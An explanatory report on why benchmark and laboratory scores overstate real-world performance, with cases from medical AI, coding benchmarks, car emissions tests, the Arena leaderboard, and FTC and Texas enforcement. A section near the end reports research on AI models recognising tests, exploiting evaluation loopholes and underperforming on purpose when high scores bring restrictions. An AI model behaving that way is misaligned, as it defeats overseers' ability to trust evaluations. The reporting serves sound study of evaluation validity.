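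The field gap can't be calculated by subtracting these results from the companies' figures, for two reasons. First, the veterans' programme refers patients with any sign of disease, even a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel, while many health systems refer only those with moderate or worse disease. When the researchers looked only at moderate or worse disease, three algorithms were about as sensitive as the screeners. Second, the researchers agreed not to reveal which company made which algorithm. EyeArt's maker took part, but nobody outside the study can match its published figures to its result on the veterans.

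The secrecy was meant to encourage companies to join, but only five of the 23 that Lee and colleagues invited completed the study. A company that expected a bad result had good reason to decline, so the other companies' algorithms may well be worse than the seven that were tested.

Results also differed between the two cities. Atlanta routinely used drops to widen patients' pupils and trained its technicians to retake bad photographs, and screeners found only 2.5% of its visits unreadable, compared with 16.2% in Seattle. The algorithms did better overall in Atlanta, but when they flagged a patient there, they were right only 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 42% to 63% in Seattle. About 15% of visits in Atlanta called for a referral, compared with 30% in Seattle. Most of that gap arose because an unreadable image also counts as a reason to refer. As with the sepsis alerts, a flag is less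 likely to be right when fewer patients should be flagged.

Later studies are more encouraging. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a review of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. These figures cover only readable images, so a clinic like Seattle's would need an alternative for the roughly one visit in six without them. Camera type and the income level of the setting explained part of the variation between studies. For some clinics, improving the camera or technique may narrow the gap more than switching algorithms.

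### From written code to released software

Software companies can count nearly everything their developers do, and the measured effect of AI depends heavily on what they count. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

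AI speeds up only some of the steps in a project, which is one reason a gain shrinks by the final outcome. For example, a release might take a team 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent on planning, review, testing and talking to customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), it takes 13 hours instead of 36. The whole release then takes 77 hours, and the team can produce 30% more releases. A team that spent 80 of its 100 hours on coding could produce about 106% more releases with the same AI. These shares are invented, but if real companies differ in this way, a ratio of releases to coding activity from one set of companies might not hold for another.

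The increase can also be smaller than this. If reviewers are a separate group already working at full capacity, faster coding gives them a longer queue, and the number of releases doesn't change. Some of the extra code may never have been meant for release, such as quick prototypes that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. More releases also don't necessarily bring more downloads, since users have limited time to try new software.

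*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise. This is reassuring about quality, because rushing to meet the target could easily have made developers more careless.

If the total number of changes doubles and the share reverted stays constant, the number of reverted changes also doubles. If the company had reverted 2% of 1,000 changes before, it would now revert 40 instead of 20. Reverts also don't capture all bad code, because developers often patch a faulty change instead. The study of merged AI changes described earlier found that they had higher odds of a later fix than human ones. The order also makes the doubling hard to interpret, because developers who know that their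 manager counts pull requests can split one large change into two small ones, with or without AI.

### What the records leave out

The hospital studies measured how well the software identified patients, but not whether those patients benefited. Wong and colleagues, for example, did not design their study to measure deaths. To estimate the benefit, a hospital needs a comparison group like the one in the medical advice trial. If the software monitored every patient, the hospital's records contain no such group.

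Some failures never enter the records. The 2026 sepsis study could count a case only if staff eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model raised no alert and the doctors also missed the sepsis, the study would count the patient as not having sepsis and the lack of an alert as correct.

People also change what they do once they have the system. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can make the patient more likely to meet that definition. But if an early alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition and the alert counts as false. These effects were probably small in the 2026 study, because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. Running a model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, avoids both problems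 but can't show how staff will respond to the alerts. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals run a model silently before they switch the alerts on.

The data that regulators collect on self-driving cars on public roads have the same problems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines two American sources that people often use to compare companies. California has required companies to report disengagements, in which a test car leaves automated mode. Each company chose its own routes and conditions, and the reports left out tests on private roads and in other states. NHTSA collects crash reports nationally, but some companies learn of more crashes than others do, several reports may describe the same crash, and the reports don't include the miles driven.

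A crash count can be badly misleading without those miles. If one company has 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 5 in 1 million, the first has four times as many crashes but less than half the crash rate. Even the rates could mislead if the second company drives mainly in city centres, which is again a problem of case mix.

Better data usually come from the operator. One study compared crashes over 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver with estimates for human drivers, which was possible because Waymo knew its own mileage. Lin and colleagues accept that such studies are often the only technically sound ones available, but they want operators to disclose their methods and let others repeat the analysis where possible. Millions of miles are still too few to show a difference in safety for the rarest and most serious crashes, which takes hundreds of millions.

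Published examples of AI in use are also a selected group. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 documented cases from education, health care, software and law, including the first sepsis model, in which good benchmark results had not led to comparable benefits. The collection shows that such failures occur in many fields, but it can't show how common they are. The cases are not a random sample of AI systems in use, and people have little reason to write about a system that works as advertised.

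## How training and test recognition make a correction go stale

A publisher fits an adjustment factor to past products, so it works for a new product only if test scores and field performance are still related in the same way. That relationship often changes once a high score helps developers win customers or satisfy regulators, because they then have a reason to raise the score, and some ways of raising it do little for performance in use. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

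### Europe's older fuel test

The best-documented case is Europe's previous laboratory test for cars. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official CO2 figures with road data for about 1.3 million cars. Real emissions were 8% above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 39% above it for cars from 2017. Estimates vary with the data used. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) reports 9% for 2001 and 42% for 2016. The figures given earlier for this test are slightly lower.

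Between 2001 and 2017, official emissions from the average new car fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 g/km, but emissions on the road fell by only about 10%, from 182 to 163 g/km. Applying the 8% gap measured in 2001 to the official 2017 figure would give an on-road estimate of about 129 g/km, which is 34 g/km too low.

Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, but began falling by about 3% a year around the time the EU set binding targets in 2009. The gap between official and real-world emissions also tended to jump when a carmaker launched a new generation of a model. This suggests that carmakers were getting better at the test, since drivers are unlikely to change their habits whenever a new model comes out.

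Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues (2015), in *From Laboratory to Road*, an earlier edition, estimated what caused the gap in 2014:

| Cause | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Flexibilities in the laboratory test, such as the battery's charge and special driving techniques | More than half |
| Flexibilities in measuring road load, the air and rolling resistance that the laboratory simulates | About a quarter |
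| Technologies that save more fuel in the test than on the road, such as stop-start systems | About a tenth |
| Equipment that the test leaves switched off or doesn't fully count, such as air conditioning | About a tenth |

By this estimate, at least three-quarters of the gap came from leeway in the test rules. The exact shares are uncertain, and TNO (2016), a Dutch research institute, warned that no single category could fully explain why the gap grew. But a separate check by ICCT (2016) supports the point about road load. It found that inaccurate road-load values made official CO2 figures 7.2% too low on average in Europe, compared with 1.8% in the United States.

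Building the trend into the factor would not have worked either. The 2015 edition projected a gap of 49% by 2020 if the old test stayed in use, but the gap stopped growing after 2015. By then carmakers had met that year's target, so they had little pressure to cut official emissions further for a while, and they may also have run out of loopholes.

Refitting the factor regularly keeps the average right but can put makers who don't exploit the test at a disadvantage. Suppose two cars both emit 150 g/km on the road, but one has an official figure of 125 and the other 100. Their ratios of road to official emissions are 1.2 and 1.5, so the average factor is 1.35. Applying that factor gives estimates of 169 g/km for the first car and 135 for the second, which favors the maker with the lower test result.

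### Contamination

An AI developer can unintentionally gain the same kind of advantage through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because its tasks come from public software projects, which many developers use as training data.

OpenAI said it dropped the benchmark in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that the project might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

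OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. The models were versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

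The size of the effect probably depends on how long the questions have been public. In the mathematics comparison described earlier, models lost 14 points on new versions of the 2024 competition problems but only 7 on new versions of the 2025 ones.

Contamination can change the direction of the correction a model needs. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, the score will be too low for a model that has never seen the task. A model that has seen the original fix can supply the name and pass, but that knowledge won't help it with a new issue at a company, so its score can be too high.

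Moving to a new benchmark helped only for a while. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI found less contamination there, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests were lax or because it had guessed or learned what they required.

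### Training on tasks that a program can mark

Keeping the questions private prevents contamination, but a developer can still train a model on similar tasks. In one common method, the model attempts many tasks, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the kinds of answers that passed more likely. The METR researcher cited earlier argues that this training makes it hard to build automatically graded tests that don't overstate real performance.

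A model trained this way can do well on a test it has never seen because the test shares a format with its training tasks. Typically, both give complete instructions and have answers that a program can check. Much real work has neither feature, so the model's skill may only partly carry over to it.

METR's point is based on reasoning about how training works, not on measurement. Training on graded tasks also builds real skill, and a correction factor goes stale only if scores and field performance improve at different rates. The maintainer review comes closest to testing this, but it was too small to settle the question.

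*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly how training can raise a score. Its experiment used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers kept the amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits for other tasks were limited.

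LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't apply to the Arena, where people vote. That is a fair defence of the Arena, but the experiment still shows that a benchmark score can double without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

Human graders don't necessarily solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. If developers trained models on maintainers' decisions to accept or reject code, those decisions could also become a less reliable measure.

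### Choosing which result to publish

Developers can also raise a published score by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the Arena before it launched Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

Every score includes some luck, and the highest of many scores probably had more good luck than most. If the variants are equally good and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of s, the best score will on average be too high by:

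- 1.5 × s with 10 variants
- 2.0 × s with 27 variants
- 2.2 × s with 50 variants

If s is 10 Arena points, the best of 27 scores would be about 20 points too high. A 100-point lead on the Arena means winning about 64% of votes, so 20 points is a small advantage, but it can be enough to pass several rivals.

The size of the real effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports two different gains from its simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena says the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

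Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. Both sides are right, since a developer can benefit from that noise by publishing only the higher score.

New votes remove the luck, but they don't help if the developer chose a variant that suits Arena voters better than it suits buyers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. In a separate post, Willison criticised the Arena's first reply for not addressing developers' practice of testing dozens of models and publishing only the best score.

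The Arena has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants privately, but a score from private testing stays preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. A publisher could correct for the remaining luck if developers disclosed how many variants they had tried. If a developer runs a benchmark several times and reports its best run, a publisher could make the same correction by knowing the number of runs.

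### Volkswagen's defeat device

A correction fails more completely when a product can recognise the test. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. The software used cues such as steering wheel position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

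The cars met the standard in the laboratory. Yacobucci (2015), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reported that they emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen had put the software in nearly half a million cars sold in the United States.

Two hypothetical diesel cars each emit 90 units in the laboratory, below the limit of 100. On the road, the car without a defeat device emits 110 units and the car with one emits 2,000. Their ratios of road to laboratory emissions are 1.2 and 22.2, which average 11.7. Multiplying the laboratory result by this average gives about 1,050 units for both cars, which is nearly ten times the true figure for the car without the device and about half the true figure for the other.

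A separate multiplier for the second car would work only until its maker changed the software. An update could double the car's road emissions or cut them to a tenth without affecting the laboratory result, because the test measures a mode that drivers never use. The loopholes in the fuel test were less damaging in this respect, because a more efficient engine would still usually have improved both the official figure and the road figure.

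### Do AI models behave differently when tested?

A language model can learn to recognise tests during training, without anyone programming it to. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Test recognition can therefore make scores too low as well as too high.

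*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use, using 746 records of conversations and computer tasks. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. Among the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The records of real use came from public sources, so results on a developer's own traffic could differ.

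Contamination can make a test easier to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) notes that models sometimes identify well-known benchmarks such as SWE-bench from memory. More realistic tests seem harder to recognise. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance at telling the institute's real coding sessions from test runs on ordinary tasks, but when asked, they could pick out the scenarios that tested whether they would sabotage research.

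It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test recognition changed its behaviour on safety tests. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the test.

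For ordinary coding or mathematics scores, I expect recognition to matter less than contamination or training, since a model usually has no obvious reason to do worse work for a real user. Safety tests are more vulnerable to recognition. If a model takes no harmful action in 1,000 tests that it can recognise, multiplying its score by any correction factor still gives an estimate of zero harmful actions in real use. A better estimate would need tests that the model can't tell from real use, or data from real use, like the data from fuel monitors in European cars.

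### Field studies and model turnover

Field data could reveal that a factor has gone stale, but they take time to collect. Even for cars, the data behind the 2017 figures came in October 2018 and the results in January 2019. Studies of AI can take months or years:

| Study | Newest system tested | Results |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first developer trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025 | July 2025 |
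| METR's maintainer review | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from autumn 2025 | March 2026 |
| Medical advice trial | Models from 2024 | 2026 |
| MASAI breast screening trial | Software in use from April 2021 | Interval cancers in 2026 |

Leading language models change much faster than this. Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and a safety report on Opus 4.7 in April, and Opus 4.8 led the FrontierCode benchmark by June. According to the METR note, AI time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, which means they doubled roughly every three and a half months.

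METR's first developer trial was quick for field research, with about five months of data collection and results the following month. But by the time a publisher had enough such trials to fit a correction factor, the oldest results could describe models that few people still used.

The error this delay causes depends on how fast the gap is changing. If maintainers' acceptance of AI code falls behind test scores by another 9.6 points a year, as METR's uncertain estimate suggests, a factor based on code from six months earlier would be off by about 5 points. A stable gap would cause no such error, but a publisher can't tell whether the gap is stable without recent field data, which is one reason to give a factor an expiry date.

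Some gaps may change more slowly than others. People who leave out important symptoms when they describe an illness will probably do much the same with next year's chatbot, but a gap caused by lax software tests could change as soon as a developer trains its next model to write cleaner code.

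## How buyers and regulators read headline scores

Even an accurate adjustment factor could lead to bad decisions if people misread the corrected figure. For example, the way a fuel economy label expresses a car's efficiency affects which car people choose.

### The mpg illusion

Over 10,000 miles, replacing a 10 mpg car with a 20 mpg car saves 500 gallons of fuel (1,000 − 500). Replacing a 25 mpg car with a 50 mpg car saves only 200 gallons (400 − 200), although the rise in mpg is two and a half times as large. People tend to assume that equal rises in mpg save equal amounts of fuel, a mistake that Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* calls the mpg illusion.

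The researchers Richard Larrick and Jack Soll described the illusion in 2008 after three experiments. In the first, 77 students ranked five car replacements by how much fuel each would save. Sixty percent ranked them by the rise in mpg, and only 1% ranked them by the actual saving. On average, the students put a change from 34 to 50 mpg first, though it saves about 94 gallons over 10,000 miles, while a change from 18 to 28 mpg saves 198.

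In the second experiment, students said how much they would pay for more efficient versions of a 15 mpg car. They offered too little for the 19 and 25 mpg versions and too much for the 55 mpg version, compared with what each would save in fuel.

The third experiment tested whether people choose better when they also see fuel use in gallons per 100 miles. In the scenario, a town has 100 cars that get 15 mpg and 100 that get 34 mpg, and each car covers 10,000 miles a year. The town can replace the first group with 19 mpg cars, which saves 14,035 gallons a year, or the second with 44 mpg cars, which saves 6,684. Of the people who saw only mpg figures, 25% chose the plan that saves more fuel, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

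People make a related error when they average ratings. In an experiment by Gamliel (2015), car A gets 11 mpg in the city and 24 on the highway, while car B gets 14 and 19. The simple averages are 17.5 for A and 16.5 for B. But a driver who covers equal distances in the city and on the highway gets about 15 mpg from A and 16 from B, because the city miles burn more fuel. In choices like this one, about 70% of participants picked the less efficient car.

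The participants in these experiments weren't spending their own money, so real buyers might take more care. American labels now also print fuel used per distance, though less prominently than mpg.

### Choosing a unit for an AI score

A success rate can mislead in the same way as miles per gallon. Suppose a company runs a coding model on each task until an attempt works, and pays for every attempt. To finish 100 tasks, a model that succeeds 20% of the time needs 500 attempts on average, one that succeeds 40% of the time needs 250, and one that succeeds 80% of the time needs 125. Going from 20% to 40% saves 250 attempts, twice as many as going from 40% to 80%.

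A company that allows one attempt per task and has staff fix the failures would value the same models differently. Out of 100 tasks, its staff would fix 80 with the first model, 60 with the second and 20 with the third, so moving from the second to the third saves twice as much work as moving from the first to the second. Neither company can read its saving directly from the success rates.

| Success rate | Attempts to finish 100 tasks | Failures to fix after one attempt at 100 tasks |
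|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 80 |
| 40% | 250 | 60 |
| 80% | 125 | 20 |

An adjustment factor doesn't solve this problem, because the corrected score is still a percentage. A publisher could reduce the problem by reporting the outcome that buyers pay for. For example, multiplying a test score of 60% by METR's ratio of 0.58 gives about 35%. The publisher could then write that out of 100 issues, maintainers would probably accept the model's first attempt at 35 and send back or reject 65. The 65 is probably more useful to a manager who has to find people to deal with those issues.

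Gamliel's result is a reason to be cautious about overall scores that average several benchmarks. If a company pays per attempt, a very low success rate on one task can cost it more than a high rate on another saves, and a simple average doesn't show this.

The fleet experiment also suggests a limit to what better labels can do. Even when shown the helpful figures, 36% of people chose the worse plan.

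### What is known about AI buyers

There is much less evidence on how companies read AI scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that companies use coding benchmarks to decide which tools to buy. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine factor in choosing a model.

This is thin evidence of how buyers decide. A manager may look at a leaderboard and then choose on price, security or a trial with the company's own code. A survey about inputs can't distinguish that manager from one who simply buys the top-ranked model. Researchers could fairly easily run a version of the fleet experiment in which purchasing managers choose between two AI models after seeing either raw or corrected scores. Published evidence on public bodies seems even thinner.

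Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team so that the model can handle bug triage. Correcting the 70% would not help this director much, because the benchmark tests fixing issues, whereas triage mostly involves deciding which reports are real and which are urgent.

Developers sometimes print warnings beside their scores. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5 marked its SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note about evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Like the mileage warning on American fuel labels, these notes don't include the size of the correction, so readers can't tell whether to subtract 2 points or 20.

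Scores on private benchmarks are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't give results for other companies' models or details of how it built the test. A reader can take the scores as weak evidence that the newer model is better, but can't use them to compare either model with a competitor's. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those from internal tests, to come with an audit trail.

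### One model, two headline scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Both figures come from ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

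The two setups differ mainly in what the model keeps between requests. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes to itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations so that they fit in its context window. In September, ARC Prize published a detailed comparison of the two setups on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it ran with different amounts of reasoning.

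| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.6 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 2.7 |

Even for this one model, no single multiplier converts scores from one setup to the other. The model did better with no reasoning in the adapted setup than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. The best adapted run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

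ARC Prize treats both scores as valid measures of different things. The standard setup compares all companies' models under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores.

OpenAI had already complained that the standard setup made its models look worse than they were. Its July post about the older GPT-5.6 Sol, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two memory settings switched on.

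That objection is reasonable, because any developer can switch on the same settings. A customer who builds on OpenAI's service in the usual way would therefore be closer to the adapted setup, while one whose software discards the model's reasoning between requests would be closer to the standard setup. But both figures are laboratory scores, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

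Comparing scores across the two setups can mislead readers. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced the 99.9% near the top. Many news reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard setup, the newer model scored 62.7%, about 8 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. The mixed comparison makes that nearly 13 times.

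Some scores also changed after publication. *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch post and found changes to five figures, according to TNW. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within a short time. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher figure came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run.

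A perfect score also didn't guarantee satisfied users. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the 100% and users' complaints in its headline. Mowshowitz found that most feedback was negative and that the model was extremely good at hard problems but often failed to work out what its user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with. People who post about a new model are not a random sample, so their complaints can't be used to calculate a correction to the score. But ARC-AGI-3 has no user for the model to misunderstand, so this kind of failure wouldn't affect the score.

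### Workado's 98% accurate detector

Regulators have so far dealt with misleading AI scores mainly through general consumer protection law. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces that figure to a model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted it online. Workado used the model in its product without testing it on the marketing copy and other everyday text that its customers typically submitted. The students had tested it on other kinds of text, though, and had posted their results with the model.

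| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on other text, human and AI-written | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written text detected, other text only | 53.2% |

Correcting Workado's claim did not require an adjustment factor, because a better figure for its customers' texts was available from the same source as the 98.3%.

The FTC's publicity then caused some confusion. In its press release, the FTC contrasted the advertised 98% with "just 53 percent", which it called the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and compared the product to a coin toss. EPIC (2025), a privacy campaign group, repeated that the service was only 53% accurate. But the 53.2% figure covers only AI-written texts, while accuracy also counts the human-written texts that the tool correctly clears. The like-for-like comparison is between 98.3% and 74.5%.

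The difference matters to users. If the students' mixed test had equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, and both results came from the same version of the model, the tool cleared about 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2). A coin would clear 50%. Using those rates, its accuracy would depend heavily on who was using it:

- A marketing firm where AI writes 90% of the texts would get an accuracy of about 57%.
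- A teacher whose students use AI for 10% of their essays would get about 92%.

Out of 100 essays, ten written by AI and 90 by students, the tool would catch about five of the AI essays and wrongly flag about four of the students'. Roughly two in five flags would therefore accuse someone unfairly, even though the teacher's figure looks respectable. The FTC's comparison to a coin toss is fair for one group, the users who only want to know whether the tool would detect their AI-written copy.

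Workado settled without formally admitting wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*. It had to email its customers a letter, drafted by the FTC, saying it has stopped making the claims and won't make new ones unless it can prove them.

The order comes close to requiring a link between test results and conditions of use. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that Workado needs competent and reliable evidence of sufficient quality, quantity and timeliness to claim that a detector works. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The evidence must be sufficient each time the company repeats the claim, so an old test may no longer be enough when new AI models come out. These terms bind only Workado,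 but they show other companies what the FTC expects.

### An error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products.

The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The attorney general's announcement doesn't appear to include an observed error rate, so readers can't calculate how far off the claim was, although they can for Workado.

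Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate. It said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which involved no financial penalty. The company did agree to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance, how customers should use the products and how the products could cause harm.

Showing that severe errors occur less than once per 100,000 takes a lot of evidence. If the rate is per summary, a company that found no severe errors in 100,000 summaries could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 3 per 100,000. To support the stronger claim, it would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, and someone qualified would have to check each one against the patient's record. Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries for its customers, so it had enough material, but checking a summary takes much more work than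 producing one.

The figure also depends heavily on the definition of "severe". Mukundan and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 emergency department visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information, although the average potential for harm was low. That study tested a different product and counted all errors, so it doesn't contradict the figure from Pieces. But a hospital that reads "less than 1 per 100,000" without the definition could easily believe the summaries rarely contain mistakes. Pieces said it was working on a way to classify hallucinations by risk, because the industry lacked one. An agreed classification would make such claims easier to compare.

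### What regulators ask for

Both cases began after companies had made their claims. Some rules instead require evidence before anyone uses a system. Mukundan and colleagues review the provisions in the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 covers assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Articles 13 to 15 cover human oversight, accuracy, robustness and information for the organisations that deploy a system.

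Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to link test results to real-world performance. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a system's instructions must state the level of accuracy that it was tested against and that users can expect, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A developer could probably comply by giving a test score and a list of such circumstances. The Act doesn't require an estimate of how much each one would lower the score. A general coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

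American guidance from NIST is voluntary but more explicit about the concepts. The MEASURE 2.5 section of its AI risk management playbook distinguishes three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Internal validity is whether the evidence supports the conclusion in the setting studied, and external validity is whether that conclusion also holds elsewhere. The playbook recommends that organisations document their assumptions and respond when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

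Mukundan and colleagues think these rules should focus on the specific claim behind a decision. They propose a "Validity Case", in which an institution states the claim it relies on, gives the evidence, defines the limits of its use and says what will happen if the evidence fails. The developer would supply evidence about what the system can do in general, and the organisation using it would have to show that this evidence applies to its own people and procedures. No universal accuracy threshold would apply, because the evidence needed depends on how serious the errors are and whether they can be reversed.

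Their main example is an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically with a model that predicts who will stay for a year. The model did well on past employees, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is making three claims, and the test supports only part of the first:

1. The model can predict how long applicants will stay. The employer tested it only on people it had hired, who may differ from those it turned away.
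2. A low score means poor diligence. People also leave because of working conditions or better offers.
3. Rejecting people with low scores improves recruitment. The employer hasn't tested this at all.

An assessor would make the employer withdraw the second claim and would forbid automatic rejection until there was evidence for the third. An adjustment factor could help only with the first claim, by estimating how much accuracy falls among applicants the employer had never hired.

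Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in which access to GPT-4 improved results in mathematics practice. When the researchers removed that access, the students who had used it did worse than classmates who had never had it. A school that treated the practice results as a measure of learning would have concluded that GPT-4 helped students learn, when it had done the opposite. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided the problem.

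### Can regulators use the data they already collect?

Lin and colleagues make a related proposal for data from systems already in use. Their argument grew out of the crash and disengagement reports on self-driving cars described earlier. Before anyone uses such data to compare systems, they want an "evaluation contract" that specifies:

- the ability that the comparison is about, and why the recorded event is a good measure of it
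- the opportunities for that event to occur, such as miles driven
- the conditions and users that the conclusion covers
- how the operator detects, classifies and reports events
- who has access to the data, who chose the comparison and whether outsiders can check it

The last item is the hardest to satisfy, because the operators who hold the best data also have an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues suggest outside audits and controlled access to the data.

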